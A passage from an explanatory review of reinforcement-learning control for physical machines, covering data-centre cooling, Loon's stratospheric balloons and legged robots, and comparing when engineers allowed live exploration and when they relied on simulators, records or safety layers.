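### Why later data-centre projects stayed offline

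These trials succeeded, but live exploration did not become standard. Meta's *simulator based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) warns that a policy learning online could break service requirements or let equipment overheat. Meta chose an offline approach that combined records from thousands of sensors with simulations of conditions that had not yet occurred in its data centres.

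*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a controller that was also trained from records. The evidence is stronger than for DeepThermal, which had the same lead author, Xianyuan Zhan. Zhan and colleagues report that, in 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre, the controller reduced the cooling system's energy use by 14 to 21% and violated no safety or operating limits. If violations were equally likely at any time, 2,000 hours without one would put the 95% upper bound on their rate at about one every four weeks.

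These savings are higher than those in the two Google projects, but this is weak evidence about how offline learning compares with live learning, because the projects used different systems and replaced different controllers. Luo and colleagues had also tuned the old controller before their trial. The controller trained on records does show that a cooling system can perform well without live exploration if its records are good enough.

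Long trials of this kind are still uncommon. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) concludes that evidence from deployment has not kept up with increasingly sophisticated algorithms.

### Balloons that steer by changing height

Loon, an Alphabet subsidiary, used balloons in the stratosphere to provide internet access. A Loon balloon could not propel itself sideways, so it moved up or down to find a wind blowing in a useful direction. Its task was to stay within 50 km of a point on the ground. Winds vary with height and time, forecasts are often wrong, and the balloon measured the wind only at its own location.

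A balloon controller's mistakes develop slowly and usually result in the balloon drifting out of range. Loon still trained its policy in a simulator, probably more because of the amount of experience required than because of the danger. Candido (2020), in *Drifting Efficiently Through the Stratosphere Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, says that training used tens of millions of simulated flight hours. Loon's entire fleet had flown about one million hours by the first live test.

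A safety layer around the trained network kept the balloon within its operating limits. In July 2019, Loon flew one balloon with the learned policy over Peru and another nearby with its conventional controller. The learned policy kept its balloon consistently closer to the target. A 39-day test over the Pacific totaled nearly 3,000 flight hours, with an average of about three balloons in the air at once. The learned policy kept balloons in range more often and used less power, and Loon then adopted it for normal operations. *Seasonal Station-Keeping of Short Duration High Altitude Balloons using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the average time within 50 km of the target was about 55%.

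Bellemare, Candido and colleagues (2020), in *Autonomous navigation of stratospheric balloons using reinforcement learning*, argued that wind uncertainty and the need for real-time decisions ruled out conventional control techniques. Loon closed in 2021, but researchers could still test this claim in a public simulator that includes a version of Loon's policy.

Pasetsky, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *High-Altitude Balloon Station-Keeping with First Order Model Predictive Control*, replaced the policy with a planner that needs no training. Every 72 minutes, it uses a model of the balloon and an estimate of the winds to plan the next 12 hours. In 10,000 simulated two-day flights, the planner kept the balloon in range 39.4% of the time, compared with 31.8% for Loon's policy. It also ran the battery too low less often. (The figure of 55% from real flights is not comparable, because the simulated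 flights had random locations and dates.)

The planner takes about 0.13 seconds of computing per step, over 100 times as long as the policy. That would be too slow for magnetic control on TCV but hardly matters for a balloon that needs a command every few minutes. The planner depends on an accurate wind estimate, and its advantage disappeared when Pasetsky and colleagues increased the forecast errors to about three times their usual size. It has also flown only in simulation, where its most detailed model matches the simulated balloon's physics. Still, the planner beat Loon's policy under normal errors even with its simplest model, so planning may be a better choice than offline training or live exploration for a slow machine with a good model.

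### Legged robots

A robot that loses its balance hits the ground in less than a second, but the fall usually does little damage to a small robot, which can try again immediately. Researchers have therefore taught small robots to walk both in simulation and directly on the hardware.

*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) trained policies in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot about the size of a large dog. The robot's rigid legs were easy to simulate but its motors were not, so the researchers recorded the real motors for a few minutes and trained a network to imitate them inside the simulator. The policies ran on the robot without further training. With them, the robot walked faster than it had with earlier controllers and could get up after a fall.

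*DayDreamer* (2022) fitted a dynamics model to a four-legged robot's experience and trained the policy inside that model, without using a simulator. The robot learned to roll off its back, stand up and walk in about an hour. When the researchers then began pushing it, it learned within ten minutes to resist the pushes or get up again. In *A Walk in the Park* (2022), Smith, Kostrikov and Levine trained a similar robot to walk in about 20 minutes on several kinds of ground.

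Faster simulators have since weakened the case for learning on hardware. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) trains walking policies for two-legged robots in about 15 minutes on one graphics card, using domain randomisation, rough ground and simulated pushes. Training in simulation avoids falls on hardware early in learning, which matters more for a humanoid because it is taller than a small four-legged robot and more likely to damage itself when it falls. Learning on hardware is still useful when the ground or the robot differs from anything in the simulator.

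### What decided whether a controller could explore

The table compares the machines. The entries for cost and time are rough judgements, since few of the studies measured them.

| Machine | Cost of a failure | Time to correct an error | Simulator | Records | Preparation | Live exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCV, magnetic control | Lost discharge, sometimes damage | Milliseconds | Good for plasma shape | Few or none for new shapes | Physics simulator | No |
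| Coal-fired plant | Possibly disastrous | Probably seconds to minutes | No accurate one | Long, but limited to operators' habits | Records and a filtered dynamics model | No |
| Data-centre cooling | Slower or damaged servers | Minutes | Varies | Large, often narrow | Operating limits (Google), simulator (Meta) or records (Zhan and colleagues) | Only at Google |
| Commercial chillers | Discomfort, wasted energy | Minutes to hours | None available | Under a year, little variation | Records, limits and a fallback controller | Yes, 5% of steps |
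| Stratospheric balloon | Lost coverage, rarely a lost balloon | Hours | Good, apart from wind errors | Long flight and weather records | Simulator and safety layer | No |
| Small legged robot | A fall, usually harmless | Under a second | Good if it includes the motors | Few needed | Simulator, or almost none | In some projects |

The severity of a possible failure best explains where engineers accepted live exploration. Every machine they explored on could survive the likely mistakes, either because the mistakes did little harm or because limits and a fallback controller kept them small. Teams also tried new rampdowns and microwave settings on DIII-D, which could withstand the resulting disruptions. No team explored freely on a coal-fired plant, where a mistake could be disastrous.

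The time available to correct an error is a poorer guide to whether a controller trains in simulation or on hardware. Loon trained in simulation even though balloons allow hours to correct an error, while small robots learned on hardware despite having less than a second to prevent a fall. Time matters mainly when a failure is expensive, because it determines whether a fallback controller can prevent the failure.

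Exploration was acceptable where failures would do little harm, but that did not make it necessary. Loon had a simulator that could supply far more experience than its balloons. At Google and in the Trane buildings, the settings that the controller had to choose barely varied in the records. Luo and colleagues also had no accurate simulator, so exploration was the most direct way to learn what those settings did. Meta judged the risk differently on similar equipment, so the decision also depended on how much risk the owner would accept and what other data were available.
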